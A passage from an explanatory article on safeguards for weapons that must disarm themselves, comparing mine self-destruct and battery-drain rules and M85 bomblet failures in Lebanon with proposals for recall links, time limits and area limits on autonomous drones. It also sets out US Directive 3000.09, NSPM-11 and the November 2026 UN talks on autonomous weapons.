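The protocol limits the self-destruct failure rate and the combined failure rate but sets no separate limit for the backup, so a manufacturer with a more reliable self-destruct mechanism can use a less reliable backup. If the self-destruct mechanism fails 2% of the time, the backup can fail up to 5% of the time. As with EASA's figures for drones, multiplying the two rates works only if the failures are independent. If a hard landing or a manufacturing fault tends to affect both safeguards, the backup could fail in well over 1% of the mines that need it. If it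 failed in 5% of those 1,000 mines, 50 of the original 10,000 would still work after 120 days instead of 10.

### Why a draining battery needs no command

A mine that needs electricity to explode stops working when its battery charge is too low. The battery loses charge through chemical reactions that continue on their own, so the mine doesn't need an order, a receiver or software that works correctly. An enemy can't prevent this by jamming, and it happens even if the army that laid the mines has forgotten where they are or no longer exists.

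The safeguard also tends to protect civilians when it fails, since a mine with a faulty battery usually can't detonate. The brake on the OpenPodcar2 research vehicle works similarly, engaging when its current stops, but it acts at once, while a mine's battery takes weeks to run down.

This works only for mines that need electricity. A simple mechanical mine, set off by pressure, can remain dangerous for decades.

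The battery's lifetime is also hard to get right. The battery has to last as long as the army wants the mine to work, in hot and cold weather, and then be reliably dead by day 120. If it drains more slowly than expected in the cold, the mine stays dangerous for longer.

Self-deactivation also leaves the explosive in the ground. Farmers and clearance teams can't tell from a mine's appearance whether it has deactivated, so the teams have to treat every mine as live. Self-destruction removes the mine, but the explosion can hurt someone nearby. Neither safeguard protects people during the first days, when the mine is supposed to work.

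Many governments decided that this wasn't enough. The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct, for the countries that have joined it.

### What the M85 did in Lebanon

The mines protocol sets a standard for how manufacturers design and build mines, but a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is hard to prove. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, a tester would need about 3,000 mines in a row to go dead on time, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The result would apply only to conditions like those of the test.

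The best-known evidence of how far field results can fall short of test results comes from a different weapon, the M85. This Israeli submunition is one of many small bomblets that an artillery shell scatters in the air. It should explode on landing, and some versions have a self-destruct mechanism for bomblets that don't. Supporters pointed to tests in which only about 1% of these bomblets failed.

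Israel fired M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006. In *M85* (2007), written for Norwegian People's Aid, Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern compared the number of unexploded bomblets at strike sites with the number the shells had carried. They concluded that about 10% of the self-destructing version had failed. Chris Clark, who ran the UN's mine clearance work in southern Lebanon, put the failure rate at 5% to 10%.

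| Failure rate | Dangerous bomblets left from 10,000 |
|---|---|
| About 1%, as in tests | 100 |
| 5%, the low end of Clark's range | 500 |
| About 10%, as King and colleagues found | 1,000 |

The field figures are estimates. Investigators could not always be sure how many shells had landed at a site, and someone may have removed bomblets before the count. But such errors are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

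Testing conditions probably explain part of it. A test range is usually open ground, and the ammunition has been stored and fired with care. In a war, bomblets also land in trees, on slopes and in soft soil.

An M85's self-destruct mechanism may also tend to fail in the same bomblets that fail to explode on landing. If one bomblet in ten fails to explode on landing, and the self-destruct mechanism independently fails one time in ten, 1% would be left unexploded, which is about what the tests suggested. For 10% to be left when one in ten still fails on landing, the self-destruct mechanism would have to fail in nearly every bomblet that needed it. A shared cause could do this. For example, a bomblet that doesn't arm properly on its way down may neither explode on landing nor start its self-destruct.

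The Lebanon results are a good reason to distrust a failure rate that comes only from tests. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions reflects the same distrust. It bans most cluster munitions for its members and has no exemption for weapons with a low claimed failure rate. The Lebanon results don't show that scattered mines fail as often as the M85 did, because mines use different mechanisms and the M85 had no draining battery as a backup.

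### How much of this carries over to drones

A mine is dangerous because it stays in place for weeks. A small drone reaches its target or runs out of power within hours, so a 30-day limit would not take effect during the flight. Self-deactivation could make unexploded drones safer for whoever finds them, but it would not have saved the three people in Zaporizhzhia.

A drone whose warhead worked only within a defined area and for a few minutes would be less likely to kill people somewhere its sender never intended. The time limit needs only a timer, but the area limit needs reliable position data, which is hard to get where an enemy is jamming satellite signals.

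Either limit would have to be separate from the onboard model, like a rocket's safety unit, to protect against the model's mistakes or interference. An enemy couldn't block an expiry from a distance, the way it can block a recall order. The army that sends the drone is harder to guard against, since it could leave the limit out or set it too loosely for it ever to apply. The mines protocol has the same weakness, because it relies mostly on governments to check their own weapons.

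### Should an armed drone have a recall link?

Armies have serious reasons not to want a radio link for recalling armed drones. An enemy with a jammer could stop every attack if the drones were built to turn back when they lost the link. Drones built to carry on could not be recalled while the jamming lasted, which in a war may be most of the time. An enemy could also send back a whole wave of drones through the receiver, by forging a recall order or finding the key in a captured drone.

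Radio links endanger pilots as well. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukraine was developing AI-driven drones to reduce soldiers' direct involvement in fighting, but human oversight remained critical in decisions to engage.

This objection is weaker for a link used only for recall. An enemy finds pilots by their transmissions, but a drone that only received would transmit nothing, and its sender would need to transmit only to recall it. Such a link could be worth having even if it worked only half the time, as long as nobody relied on it.

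Supporters of autonomous weapons also point out that armies can't recall an artillery shell. Some experts told Kramer that weapons with AI are safer than shells and unguided bombs because they can make decisions before striking. The comparison is only partly fair, because a shell usually lands within about a minute at a place a person chose, while a self-targeting drone may fly for much longer before its software chooses a target. That leaves more time for circumstances to change or for the sender to regret the launch.

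The case for recall is strongest when the sender would want to use it, such as after discovering that the drone is heading towards the sender's own troops, that civilians have arrived or that the software has a fault affecting a whole batch. Rights groups and the Red Cross go further and oppose AI weapons without a human in the loop, because that would leave software to interpret the laws of war.

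A recall link lets a sender correct a mistake, but it probably wouldn't have helped in Zaporizhzhia. Local air defence officials said Russia had been deliberately aiming these drones at petrol stations, so there is little reason to think an operator would have called one off.

### What US policy requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to a primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive neither bans weapons that select their own targets nor requires every weapon to have a recall link.

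It does require a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A drone without a link can't get that input, so it can comply only by ending the engagement itself. The rule therefore works like a time limit and a boundary, but it doesn't specify how reliable they must be, whereas the mines protocol sets numerical reliability requirements.

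The controls must also give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate the weapon's functions, but the directive doesn't require this to be possible after launch. The directive also adopts the Pentagon's principle that AI should be "governable", which includes an ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The word "deployed" suggests weapons already in use, but a developer could argue that an onboard monitor satisfies the principle without any radio.

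Supervision affects how much scrutiny a weapon gets. If operators can end an engagement before the weapon does unacceptable damage, and the weapon defends a base, a ship or a vehicle against objects such as incoming missiles, it can go without a special review by senior officials. A drone that nobody can contact, and that selects targets to kill or destroy, generally needs those officials' approval twice, before formal development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

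Before anyone uses the weapon, reviewers must also confirm that its makers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A drone without a radio link cannot receive the correction in flight, so reprogramming only helps with drones that have not yet launched.

The directive excludes mines. It also defines reducing failures as bringing unintended attacks down to an acceptable level while still completing the mission, not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

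Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. A commander could lift these restrictions without changing the weapon, so they offer much less protection than a limit built into it.

In a memorandum dated 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to US policy.

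The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. Nobody can do either with a drone that has no link. But the memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can, without federal knowledge and approval, disable an AI system that US forces depend on. This rules out a manufacturer's secret off-switch, though not one held by the military, and gives the designers of any recall link a strong reason to worry about forged commands.

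CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the updated definition should also cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, even if that software runs outside the weapon. Disabling one drone may also not stop an attack, because a program on the ground that chooses targets for a hundred drones can send another.

### The UN decision of November 2026

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that produced the 1996 rules on mines, met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. They agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle what it would contain or whether it would be legally binding.

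Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that a clear majority of states initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. He openly favours a treaty, but he records in detail how the wording changed. At about two in the morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

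JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the outcome to Russian and US opposition. Løvold warns that even once there is a text, opponents could use further delaying tactics at a later meeting to keep it from becoming a binding protocol.

The instrument has no agreed content yet, so it's too early to say whether it will require autonomous weapons to have a recall link, a time limit or any means of deactivation. The mines protocol shows that states can agree under this convention on exact numbers for weapons that must disarm themselves. But a mine has one simple job, and drafters would find it harder to write a test for software that decides what counts as a target.

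Consensus also gives every member a veto. Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, as others did with the Ottawa treaty on mines and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. Those treaties banned the weapons for the countries that joined, but Russia and the United States joined neither treaty.
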